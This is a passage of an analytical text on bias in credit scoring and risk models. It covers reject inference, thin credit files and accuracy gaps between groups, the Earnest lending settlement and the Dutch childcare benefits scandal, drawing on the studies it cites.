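A more ambitious version lets the chance of approval depend on repayment itself. This requires a recorded fact that predicts repayment but did not influence approval. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined 9,780 applications to a German bank that he and colleagues had analysed in 2013. They had relied on the number of months an applicant had lived at their address, which had almost no influence on approval, but he found that it had almost no connection with repayment either. None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics was suitable, nor were any of the six he examined in more than 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014. Bücker argues that this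 was inevitable, because a lender that wants to avoid defaults will use any fact that helps to predict them.

The economist James Heckman developed a two-stage model for non-random samples. Builders of a loan model first model the approval decision, then add a correction to the model of default based on how surprising each approval was. If an applicant with a poor record got a loan, the officer probably saw something else in their favor, so that borrower's repayment is weaker evidence about others with the same record.

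In practice, this method needs a fact that influenced approval but does not affect repayment. Suppose chance decides which officer an applicant meets. A strict officer approves the best 40% of our applicants, of whom 5% default. A lenient one approves 80%, of whom 15% default. The rise from 5% to 15% helps estimate what the default rate would be if the lender approved everybody. To calculate that rate, Heckman's model assumes that the unrecorded influences on approval and default follow a joint bell curve, which nobody can check for refused applicants. The model is also of little use if the lender followed its scoring rule exactly, because then there was no officer's impression to infer.

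In self-labelling, the builders train a model on approved borrowers and use it to score the refused applicants. They add the cases with the clearest scores to the training data, as if the predictions were real outcomes, and train again. This assumes that the patterns among borrowers also hold among refused applicants. If they don't, each new round trains the model on its own earlier errors. In the loan officer's case, the model would predict a 5% risk for the 600 refused applicants, and retraining on those predictions would reinforce that estimate.

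*AI-BAAM* (2025), a paper on credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, comes close to this mistake. It reports that the existing model put no refused applicants in the low-risk category, and concludes that the refusals were "not arbitrary". But the model had learned only from approved applicants, so its scores are weak evidence that the refusals were sound.

Some lenders label every refused applicant a defaulter, a cruder method that gives a default rate of 62% in our example. Others use "parcelling", in which they sort refused applicants into bands by score and assume a higher default rate in each band than among approved borrowers with the same score. This works if they guess the increase correctly, which here means guessing that refused applicants were five times as risky as approved ones.

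Credit bureau data can show how some refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. Their repayment is a fair guide to the rest only if the loans are similar and the borrowers resemble the applicants who got no loan. The second condition is doubtful, because the other lenders also chose whom to approve. If 200 of the 600 refused applicants got a loan elsewhere and 15% of them defaulted, applying that rate to all 600 would give an overall risk of 11%. That is closer to the true risk than 5%, but still too low. Bureau data can also be expensive or unavailable, and it is sparsest for people with little credit history.

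The last approach is to approve a few applicants at random. The lender doesn't need a theory about why it refused people, but the choice must be truly random, the loans must be on the usual terms, and there must be enough cases. If the lender approved 100 of the 600 applicants it would otherwise refuse, it would expect 25 defaults. The default rate in a sample of that size will usually fall between about 17% and 33%, which puts the estimate for all 1,000 applicants between 12% and 22%. The lender loses money on the extra defaults. The sample may also include too few members of a small group to estimate that group's default rate. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of its members.

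### A test on randomly approved loans

Because random approval is expensive, most researchers have tested reject inference on borrowers whom a lender had already approved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used better data from Monedo, an online lender, which supplied records of small-loan applications from customers in Spain, with 2,409 inputs for each. Monedo had accepted 39,579 applications and refused 18,047. It had also approved 1,967 at random, including some it would normally have refused. Three of the five authors worked for Monedo at the time.

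The study counted borrowers as bad if they missed payments for at least three consecutive months. Of the normally accepted borrowers, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of the random sample. Monedo usually accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random sample is representative, roughly 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have been bad. Its refusals therefore had a strong basis, but roughly 16% to 27% of those people would have repaid.

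The researchers trained a model with each form of reject inference and tested each one on the random sample. The table gives two of their measures. The first is the chance that the model ranks a bad borrower as riskier than a good one; random guessing would give 50%. The second is the share of bad borrowers among the people the model would approve, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Training method | Correct ranking | Bad borrowers among those approved |
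|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 79.8% | 23.9% |
| Count all refused applicants as bad | 66.8% | 31.4% |
| Label them by credit bureau score | 79.8% | 25.1% |
| Label them by a cut-off on the model's own score | 80.3% | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 80.4% | 24.0% |
| Heckman's two-stage model | 80.3% | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| The researchers' own self-labelling method | 81.7% | 22.1% |

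Most of the established methods made almost no difference, and some did harm. The researchers' own method is a cautious form of self-labelling. It discards the refused applicants who are least like the approved ones, because the model's predictions are least reliable for them, and those who are most similar, because they would add little information. A simple model labels only the clearest of the remaining cases, marking more as bad borrowers than good, and the researchers then train a stronger model on the result. The method would lead to about 18 fewer bad borrowers per 1,000 loans than ignoring the refused applicants. That is useful to a lender, but in the team's simulations, where the true outcomes were known, the method recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost by training only on approved borrowers.

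In simulations, Heckman's model beat the self-labelling method once staff overruled the score in more than about a fifth of decisions. This fits the theory, because overruling lets staff's unrecorded impressions affect who is approved. Monedo's process was fully automated, so its data were poorly suited to showing the model's advantage.

Leaving out refused applicants harmed the testing of models more than their training. When the researchers tested a model on approved borrowers only, their estimate of its ranking accuracy was off by about 12 percentage points. Adding refused applicants to the test data cut the error to about one point. The researchers assigned these applicants random outcomes based on their old risk scores, repeated this many times and averaged the results.

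An earlier study of the same kind of data, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019), had found a worse result. It ranked a set of models by their accuracy on accepted borrowers and again by their accuracy on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, so a lender that picked the top model from the first ranking would have done about as well by picking one at random.

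Truncation does not always do this much harm. Banasik and Crook used data from a lender that sometimes accepted nearly everyone for a while to learn from the results. Models trained only on the people it would normally have accepted predicted everyone's repayment as well as models trained on all applicants. This lender normally accepted two thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those turned out to be bad borrowers, so its ordinary records contained plenty of them to learn from. In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues found that the harm grows as the lender becomes more selective.

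### Newer tests and results by group

In 2026, Scarone and Baeza-Yates studied the effects of repeatedly retraining a loan model with reject inference. According to Bücker, they found that accuracy can rise while recall, the share of relevant cases the model catches, collapses. A lender that watched only accuracy would think the model was improving.

In *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) proposed another form of self-labelling, which uses an outlier test to choose which refused applicants to label. A conference version, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, reports a trade-off between ordinary predictive accuracy and a score designed for reject inference. The score is based on which known borrowers a model would still approve once refused applicants join the pool. It does not require the refused applicants' true outcomes, so it cannot show whether their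 new labels are correct.

None of these studies measures how well reject inference works for separate racial or other groups. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract from a team working with LendingClub data, says that researchers have paid little attention to the question. It warns that reject inference might amplify bias if a protected group is over-represented among refused applicants. It announces tests of several methods but gives no results. The warning is plausible, at least for the crudest method, which counts refusals as defaults. In the example above, that method gave group B a risk of 62%, although its members were as safe as those of group A.

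Truncation also makes it harder to check a lender for unequal treatment. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a lender can make two groups look equally creditworthy among the people it accepts while they remain unequal among all applicants. The reverse can also happen. In the earlier example with 500 applicants per group, approved borrowers defaulted equally often in both groups, so an auditor who saw only those loans would miss the difference in false positives. The auditor could still see the gap in approval rates, because measuring it requires no repayment data, but couldn't tell whether the lender had a good reason for it.

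## Thin credit files and inputs that stand in for race

Even if a lender had approved everyone in the past, it would still know more about some applicants than others. Most of its inputs come from credit bureaus, companies that collect payment records from many lenders and keep a file on each borrower. A recent graduate or immigrant may have a thin file, with few accounts or a short history, while someone who has had credit cards, a car loan and a mortgage over 20 years has a long one. Roughly half of US consumers may have trouble getting affordable credit because they have little or no credit history or struggled to repay past debts, according to *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), a fact sheet from the American non-profit research group FinRegLab.

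### Why a less accurate score hurts good borrowers

Suppose a lender rates applicants' reliability from 0 to 100 and approves anyone it estimates at 60 or more. The average applicant is a 50. Dana and Eli both deserve a 70, and both their files point to 70. But Dana's file covers 15 years of loans, while Eli's contains one credit card from last year.

A careful lender does not take either file at face value. It averages what the file indicates with what it knows about applicants in general, and it gives more weight to the kind of file that is usually more accurate. If a long file gets a weight of 0.8 and a thin one 0.4, the estimates are:

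- Dana: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66
- Eli: 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58

Dana gets the loan and Eli does not. To pass, Eli's file would have to point to at least 75, but Dana's would only have to point to 62.5.

The weights depend on how much applicants differ and how far off their files tend to be. If applicants typically differ from the average by 10 points and long files are typically wrong by 5, the weight on a long file is 10² / (10² + 5²), or 0.8. If thin files are typically wrong by about 12 points, their weight is about 0.4. A learned model does this without being programmed to, because the scores that best match the labels are close to the average when the inputs are weak predictors of repayment.

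The averaging also raises the estimates of unreliable applicants. An applicant whose file points to 30 gets an estimate of 42 if the file is thin and 34 if it is long, but is refused either way. With a cut-off of 45, a thin file could be an advantage, because an applicant whose file points to 40 would be approved with an estimate of 46 if the file were thin, but refused with 42 if it were long. Inaccurate scores therefore do most harm to good borrowers when the cut-off is above the average, as it tends to be when a lender refuses most applicants.

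### How much accuracy differs between groups

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this problem in the US mortgage market. They linked the 2009–2017 credit files of 50 million anonymous consumers to property records, lender data and a marketing database. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by estimated income.

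Rejected applicants have no mortgage to repay, so the study instead measured whether each applicant had fallen at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. This is an imperfect substitute. Among approved borrowers, 42% of those who fell that far behind on another loan also did so on their mortgage, compared with about 4% of the rest. But only 35% of borrowers with serious mortgage arrears were also behind on another loan.

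They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score. The table shows how often it ranked a defaulter as riskier than someone who repaid.

| Applicants | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Higher-income | 86.8% |
| Low-income | 78.7% |
| Non-minority | 86.3% |
| Minority | 80.5% |

Blattner and Nelson describe the credit score as 9% less accurate for low-income applicants and 7% less accurate for minority applicants. The shortfalls are 22% and 16% when accuracy is measured as the improvement over the 50% that random guessing would give.

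### The model or the data

A lender could hope to fix this with a better model. Perhaps the usual model learns mostly from the majority and applies its pattern to everyone, or perhaps the ban on using race prevents it from learning that the same fact means different things in different groups. Blattner and Nelson tested both ideas by building their own models from the files of 364,979 mortgage applicants. The most accurate used XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, with 219 inputs. Its results on applicants it had not been trained on were:

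| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 82.9% | 77.4% | 5.5 |
| One XGBoost model for everyone | 88.7% | 84.0% | 4.7 |
| A separate model for each group | 88.7% | 83.9% | 4.8 |
| One model, with the groups given equal weight | 88.6% | 84.0% | 4.6 |

The new model was more accurate for both groups, but training a separate model for each group or giving minority applicants more weight made almost no difference to the gap between them. The separate models used similar inputs in similar ways, which suggests that credit history relates to default in much the same way in both groups.

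Differences in credit files help explain why the commercial score was less accurate for minority applicants. The score ranked people with one or two accounts correctly 72% of the time, and people with 10 to 14 accounts 85% of the time. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, and it is harder to tell good risks from bad among people with such a default.

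To estimate how much this matters, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types by length, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. Group differences in the mix of file types explained 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income ones. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it does not show why the files differ.

The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no recorded default. In these thin files, the score ranked non-minority applicants correctly 82.7% of the time and minority applicants 75.2%. One possible reason is that some people borrow from lenders that do not report to the main bureaus, but the gap did not shrink when the researchers added data on payday loans (small, expensive, short-term loans). Another possibility is that these applicants' incomes are less stable. If so, more data would not remove that part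 of the gap, because no file could have predicted a default caused by a job loss or a cut in hours.

### What equally accurate scores would change

The researchers then estimated the harm caused by the inaccuracy, which required measuring how well lenders can judge applicants' risk from all the information they have, including what is not in the score. To do this, they used the fact that American banks lend more in poorer areas shortly before regulators inspect their record of serving those areas. The extra borrowers are people the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. If lenders could tell nothing about risk, these borrowers would default as often as the average borrower. The better lenders are at judging risk, the larger the difference should be. Among non-minority borrowers, 6.3% of the extra borrowers defaulted, compared with 4.2% on average. Among minority borrowers, the rates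 were 6.9% and 5.5%.

Blattner and Nelson estimated that the typical error in the credit score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. They then simulated a market in which the score was equally accurate for both groups. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, compared with 54.5% for others, closing about half of the gap. The rate of wrongful refusals, in which a lender turns down someone it would approve if it knew their risk perfectly, fell from 9.7% to 6.0%. Lenders also made fewer bad loans to minority applicants.

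Low-income applicants gained much less. Their approval rate rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%. Wrongful approvals fell from 9.9% to 5.5%, but wrongful refusals rose from 6.2% to 8.6%. More accurate scores would therefore not help every disadvantaged group get more loans. The estimates for low-income applicants are less certain, because the inspections had a weaker effect on lending to them.

In another simulation, lenders had to decide on the credit score alone, without details such as the size of the deposit or a loan officer's impressions. Wrongful refusals rose to 14.0% for minority applicants and 12.6% for low-income ones. A lender that automates its decisions using only the score could therefore make the problem worse.

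Thin files can also perpetuate themselves. Someone who is refused a loan has no chance to build a repayment record, so the next lender sees a thin file too.

### Who gains from a more flexible model

A more accurate model can raise predicted risk more for one group than for another. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) studied this with records of nearly 10 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. The researchers used facts such as income, credit score and loan size to predict which borrowers would default within three years.

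The researchers compared logistic regression, the traditional method, with a random forest, a machine-learning method. Logistic regression gives each input a weight and adds up the results, so it tends to miss complicated patterns unless its builders specify them. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees and can find thresholds and combinations of inputs by itself.

The random forest predicted default more accurately overall. It lowered the predicted risk for about 65% of White and Asian borrowers but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers, Fuster and colleagues report in a plain-language account of the study.

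One possible explanation is that the forest makes better use of legitimate information. Another is that it recovers race from inputs that act as proxies for it. The first can produce unequal results even if race has nothing to do with default. Suppose equal numbers of people have low, medium and high debts, and their true default rates are 4%, 5% and 12%. The best-fitting straight line predicts 3%, 7% and 11%. A flexible model predicts the true rates, so people with medium debts look safer than they did under the straight line, and everyone else looks riskier. If one group has more people at the two extremes, more of its members lose from the switch to the flexible model. Fuster and colleagues use a similar curve to show how a group whose members vary more can be worse off.

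In the second explanation, one group defaults more often for reasons missing from the records. No single input identifies the group, but a particular mix of income, loan type and location might. A flexible model can find that mix, and the lender can then charge everyone who fits it for the group's higher average risk.

To separate the two, the researchers first added race to the logistic regression. This gave the simple model information that a flexible one would have to derive from proxies, so the change in its predictions showed how much that information could matter. They then switched to the random forest and attributed the remaining change to flexibility, which accounted for most of the unequal effect. The split depends partly on the order of the steps, but the researchers write on the economics site VoxEU that the order does not affect their overall conclusion.

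The test could count some of the effect of recovered race as flexibility. Adding race to a logistic regression normally shifts the predicted risk of a whole group in one direction, but a forest could use recovered race in a subtler way, for example by treating the same income differently in different groups. Still, the result suggests that a lender could remove every proxy from its inputs and be left with most of the disparity.

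Fuster and colleagues also simulated how lenders would respond. Differences in predicted risk carried over into the interest rates of people who got a mortgage, but machine learning helped the disadvantaged groups get mortgages in the first place. A lender that checks only approval rates or only interest rates could therefore miss part of the effect. The study's data cover only mortgages that lenders had granted, which is the fault described in the previous section.

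### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 a student lender, Earnest Operations, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over the inputs to its loan decisions and how it had built its models. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement filed in state court, sets out the terms and allegations. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

The main input at issue was the Cohort Default Rate, which the US Department of Education calculates for each college as the average rate at which former students default on their loans. Earnest used it until September 2017 in its model for refinancing student loans, as part of a score that affected both approval and the interest rate. A graduate who had never missed a payment could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. The attorney general alleged that Black and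 Hispanic applicants were more likely to be penalised than white ones, but the settlement gives no figure for the difference.

Earnest also had a fixed rule that rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Until June 2023, the company applied this rule before assessing whether they could repay. The attorney general alleged that this risked discrimination based on national origin.

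The allegations about training data concern how one set of decisions became the basis for another. Earnest's staff had chosen the refinancing model's inputs and weights, expecting them to predict default. Until 2018, underwriters (the employees who assess applications) could also overrule the model on approval and price. They had no written policy on when to do so and did not regularly record it when they did. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm. Applicants in similar financial circumstances sometimes got different results.

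Earnest then launched a model for new student loans. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the company designed it, "in part or in whole", to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. If so, its target was Earnest's past decisions, as in the postcode example, and not simply repayment. A college's default rate or an underwriter's preference for certain careers could then influence the new model through the labels, even if neither was among its inputs. The office also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

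US lenders must give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, but Earnest's staff had to choose those reasons from a menu that sometimes left out educational inputs. When the real reason was missing, they chose another, so some applicants could not find out what had counted against them.

The settlement bars Earnest from using the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in any current or future model, and from bringing back the green-card rule in another form. The company must also:

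- test its models and fixed rules for unfair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff
- keep an inventory of its models, including the data used to train and test each one
- appoint a team to oversee its algorithms and let employees report concerns to it without reprisal
- use models it can interpret, and check that the reasons it gives for refusals are accurate
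- report to the attorney general, with annual updates for three years after the first report.

*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, emphasised both the missing tests and the use of "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions" in training. The case relied partly on disparate impact. *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, a note from the law firm Frost Brown Todd, presents it as an example of states acting while federal enforcement recedes.

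### Whether other records help people with thin files

If thin files cause much of the inaccuracy, lenders could look for evidence elsewhere, which they call alternative data. Eli may have paid rent on time for six years and never overdrawn a bank account, but a credit file may not include either fact. Bank-account records, or cash-flow data, show income, spending and savings. In the earlier example, if these records also pointed to 70 and raised the weight on Eli's evidence from 0.4 to 0.6, the estimate would rise from 58 to 62, and Eli would get the loan.

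Zhao and Cochran (2025) tested bank-account data in the full FinRegLab study, which JP Morgan Chase and Capital One funded. They combined this data with credit bureau records to predict who would default within a year on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The last column shows the share of people a cautious lender would approve if it accepted a predicted default risk of up to 3%.

| Model and data | Correct ranking | Approved |
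|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit file only | 86.5% | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, credit file and bank account | 86.8% | 65.7% |
| Machine learning, credit file only | 88.3% | 67.7% |
| Machine learning, credit file and bank account | 88.5% | 68.2% |

Bank-account data increased approvals by half a percentage point with either method, while machine learning increased them by 2.5 points. Predictions improved for every racial and income group. But the sample included few people with little or no credit history and was skewed towards people with good scores and higher incomes. Zhao and Cochran believe the bank-account data would have helped more in a sample with more thin files, but say they cannot establish this. It is therefore unclear how much Eli would gain.

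Evidence from small businesses is more encouraging. FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025), written with researchers from New York University, covers about 38,000 loans. It found that adding bank-account data to credit scores was especially useful for young firms and for entrepreneurs short of money. The scores were the owners' personal ones, so it makes sense that a firm's own bank statements would add something. Young firms, like people with thin files, have little history, but the result may not carry over to consumer loans.

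Neither study tested rent records separately. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Underwriting Models & Cash-Flow Data* describes the group's 2026 follow-up, which covers how banks manage machine-learning models and draws on discussions with several banks. The follow-up does not fill the gap in evidence on thin files.

The credit bureau Experian is working with Plaid, a firm that collects bank-account data, to offer lenders separate cash-flow scores, according to National Mortgage News' *How Experian scores thin-file borrowers with cash-flow data*. But American Banker's *How payment leaders can use cash-flow insights to boost lending* reports that lenders' reluctance to add such data to their models has held the practice back.

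Some of that caution is reasonable. Payday-loan records were also alternative data, and they did not narrow the accuracy gap in Blattner and Nelson's study. The Cohort Default Rate also came from outside the credit file, but it described other people's repayments. Bank records describe the applicant's own finances, but they can also show where someone shops, worships or sends money abroad. A flexible model could use those details as proxies for race or national origin.

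## Past suspicion used as training data: the Dutch childcare benefits case

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its officials should check. The model was given citizenship as an input, rather than inferring national origin indirectly from data such as bank records. Over roughly the same years, the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

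Labels taken from officials' earlier investigations can record whom officials suspected as well as who had made a mistake, and a model trained on them can learn the officials' bias. This is a common explanation of the Dutch model's bias, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The model also caused less of the harm than some accounts suggest.

### A benefit that parents receive in advance

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households. It covers up to 96% for low-income families and a third for high-income families, according to Amnesty International's report on the scandal, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority's benefits division, Toeslagen, pays most claims before anyone checks them, so a mistake in an application can later become a debt.

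Paying first also made the system easy to abuse. In what the press called the "Bulgarian fraud", a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. Politicians had wanted tougher enforcement since 2011, and this case added to the pressure. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to pursue organised fraud and began using the risk classification model.

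### How the model chose applications

The most detailed description of the model is in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), which questioned staff and inspected the tax authority's systems. Each month the model gave new applications and changes to existing ones a score from 0 to 1. The score estimated the risk that an application was incorrect, which includes honest mistakes, rather than the risk of fraud specifically.

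Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard listing several dozen inputs and the points for each possible value. The inputs included the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model counted people with two nationalities as Dutch if one of them was Dutch, and did not distinguish between other nationalities. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible values for citizenship were nine points apart (8 and −1). The director of Toeslagen said that not being Dutch raised the risk score, but that nobody could get a high score for that reason alone.

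Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores. A high score could delay payment of the new amount, and officials often asked the family for documents. If they approved the application, the family received the money, including any arrears. The officials could not see which inputs had led to a high score. An official who knows only that an application is suspicious has no particular fact to check, and may search the whole file until they find a problem.

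A foreign national must live in the Netherlands lawfully to receive the benefit, but the citizenship input did not show whether an applicant met this condition. A French mother registered with a Dutch municipality was as entitled to the benefit as a Dutch one, yet her citizenship raised her score. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that the tax authority could have predicted entitlement better with an input that combined nationality with registration or a residence permit. It found the model's use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory.

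### How suspicion becomes a label

An invented example shows how a model could learn from officials' suspicions. Groups A and B each submit 1,000 applications, and 100 of each group's applications contain an error. Officials distrust group B, so they check 400 randomly chosen applications from group B and only 100 randomly chosen applications from group A. They find 40 errors in group B and 10 in group A.

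What the model learns depends on what its builders do with the 1,500 applications that nobody checked:

| Training data | Error rate in group A | Error rate in group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applications, with unchecked ones labelled "correct" | 1% | 4% |
| Checked applications only | 10% | 10% |
| Checked applications only, if officials overlook half the errors in group A | 5% | 10% |

In the first row, the label "incorrect" means "checked and found incorrect". Group B looks four times as risky because officials checked it four times as often. Leaving out the unchecked applications solves this problem in the second row, but not in the third, where officials also read group B's applications more carefully.

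Unequal checking can even make the distrusted group look safer. Suppose officials check group A only when they have a concrete reason, and 100 checks find 30 errors. The error rate among checked applications is then 30% in group A and 10% in group B, the distrusted group. This resembles the bias reversal in lending, where prejudice against a group made its approved borrowers look unusually reliable.

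Officials investigated some nationalities more, but it also matters how the tax authority put together its examples of correct and incorrect applications.

### Checking the chain of events

Nathwani writes that the tax authority disproportionately investigated parents of certain nationalities and that the system then trained itself on the results. Nathwani supports this with two questionable figures, both cited to Hadwick and Lan's *Lessons to Be Learned from the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* (2021). The first is that the authority investigated about 6,047 Ghanaian recipients after detecting 120 to 150 fraudulent requests. The second is that the system flagged about 11,000 parents, a third of the total, because they were not Dutch.

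The Ghanaian case began with income tax returns, not childcare benefit claims. Officials noticed that up to 40 people a day were filing returns from one internet address, which they traced to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. Between 120 and 150 people filed these returns, nearly all of which claimed false deductions for charitable gifts. Officials suspected that someone was taking advantage of the Ghanaians. In January 2014 Toeslagen searched its database for every Ghanaian national who had recently applied for a benefit, and found 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit.

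Amnesty International also calls this an investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, documented only a database search, followed by an internal analysis that found no clear link between abuse and nationality. The tax authority says it did not investigate the applicants further. The regulator could not confirm this, and never learned why a tip concerning at most 150 people had led to a search for everyone of their nationality.

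The figure of 11,000 probably belongs to another system. Nextens, a Dutch tax information service, reports that the tax authority gave just over 11,000 people an extra check between 2012 and 2015 under a rule for selecting tax returns. The rule had five criteria, one of which was a second nationality. Someone who met the other four but had only one nationality was not checked. The childcare model cannot have selected people for having a second nationality, because it treated Dutch citizens who had one like any other Dutch citizen. The figure of "a third" may come from dividing 11,000 by 35,000, Hadwick and Lan's estimate of the number of people the scandal affected.

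The evidence that officials targeted nationalities is better. In July 2013 a Toeslagen employee requested monthly figures on applications by nationality, to look for sudden increases. He deleted the files, citing privacy rules, so nobody can now establish how often he received them. In February 2014, after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again, Toeslagen searched for every Bulgarian national who had applied for childcare benefit in the previous seven months. It found 363, classed 246 of them as risky and decided to send them letters about their claims. The Dutch cabinet later admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

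More checks would have led officials to record more faults. Christian Democrat members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, likewise argued that selecting people by nationality for income tax checks pollutes the statistics, because extra checks always lead to more corrections, and that this creates further prejudice.

It is unclear whether these records were used as labels to train the model. The University of Antwerp's summary of the case says that officials biased the model by gradually adding their manual targeting of foreigners to it. But the data protection authority does not mention the fraud team's cases when it describes the training. It does report that the fraud team sometimes looked up the model's scores for people it was already investigating. The labels could also have come from officials' checks of applications that the model had selected, which would have created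 a feedback loop even without the fraud team's cases. The authority does not say whether this happened, or how the builders treated applications that nobody had checked.

The last step is certain because citizenship was an input. The scorecards and training records confirm this for March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority says it had used citizenship since 2013.

Citizenship might also have predicted errors for more innocent reasons. The rules on entitlement are more complicated for foreign nationals, and some may have found the forms harder to understand. The tax authority removed the input in October 2018 because training showed that it no longer improved the predictions. It said that better public information and a better application form had reduced errors. If the labels had mainly recorded suspicion of foreigners, and officials had stayed equally suspicious, citizenship should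 have remained a useful predictor. Its loss of predictive value is therefore some evidence against a strong feedback loop, although other inputs may by then have carried the same information.

### How far the model taught itself

The algorithm seems to have been retrained periodically, with the points in its scorecard fixed in between. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls the model self-learning, but says that staff added new examples and trained it again, which produced a new scorecard. The regulator obtained eight scorecards, dated between March 2016 and April 2019 and three to nine months apart. Amnesty International instead describes an algorithm that could learn "independently and autonomously" and change how it worked without programmers making the changes, and the University of Antwerp says that it constantly updated its risk factors.

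Anyone who approved one of these scorecards could have seen that it had a line for nationality. The owners of a model that changes by itself from day to day may struggle to say what it is doing. Amnesty's term "black box" therefore fits the experience of parents and the officials who checked their applications better than that of the people who built the model.

The tax authority was not open about its use of nationality. In July 2017 it told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, but in April 2019 the director of Toeslagen conceded that its statements had been incorrect or incomplete. The government later argued to Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this argument, and the distinction is hard to see, since the tax authority used people's nationality to work out whether they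 were Dutch.

### Differences by descent in 2014 and 2018

Several dozen parents complained of discrimination to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens). The institute responded with a statistical study, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022). Its researchers used the tax authority's laptops to analyse data from 2014 and 2018. The authority reviewed their code but did not see their interpretation before publication.

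Parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face some form of supervision, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*. The difference was much larger in the analysis of the risk model, where people of foreign descent were eight times as likely to be selected for a further check in 2014. They were also seven times as likely to be labelled "intent or gross negligence" in 2014 and five times as likely in 2018. This label led to especially harsh debt collection.

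A modest difference in scores between two groups can lead officials to check one group at eight times the rate of the other if they check only the very highest scores. Suppose the scores in groups A and B each follow a bell curve, and the average person in group B scores higher than 76% of group A. If officials checked everyone above group A's average, they would check 50% of group A and 76% of group B, which is about 1.5 times the rate. If they set the cut-off so high that they checked only 0.13% of group A, they would check about 1.1% of group B, which is about eight times the rate.

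Citizenship may not explain the whole difference, because many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens and the model counted them as Dutch. Either the model selected foreign nationals at an even higher rate, or other inputs acted as proxies for descent. The ratios also do not include how often each group's applications contained errors, so they do not show how much of the difference was unjustified.

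The Institute did not need to establish that to assess the parents' complaints, because evidence of this kind creates a presumption of discrimination under Dutch equal-treatment law. The tax authority then has to prove in each case that it did not discriminate.

### What the model did not decide

Some accounts treat the model and the rest of the anti-fraud policy as one thing. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, writes of a policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm" that wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. But the model only chose applications for checking. Other parts of the system determined what happened next:

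| Part of the system | What it determined |
|---|---|
| Risk classification model | Which applications an official checked |
| Officials | Whether an application was wrong, and whether to treat the parent as a fraudster |
| Recovery rules | How much the parent had to repay |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | Whether the parent could repay in instalments |
| Organised-fraud team | Which childcare providers, and which of their customers, to investigate |
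| Blacklist (FSV) | Whom the tax authority kept on record as a suspected fraudster |

The model may have selected only a minority of the victims. One employee said that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications, apparently each month. That would be 1,200 a year, or about 7,000 between 2013 and 2018, far fewer than the number of victims. The model may have selected more applications than this, because Toeslagen told the National Ombudsman that officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, along with the highest-scoring ones below that. Many other parents came under suspicion through the organised-fraud team, which mostly investigated childcare providers after tips from the police, health services or other tax offices.

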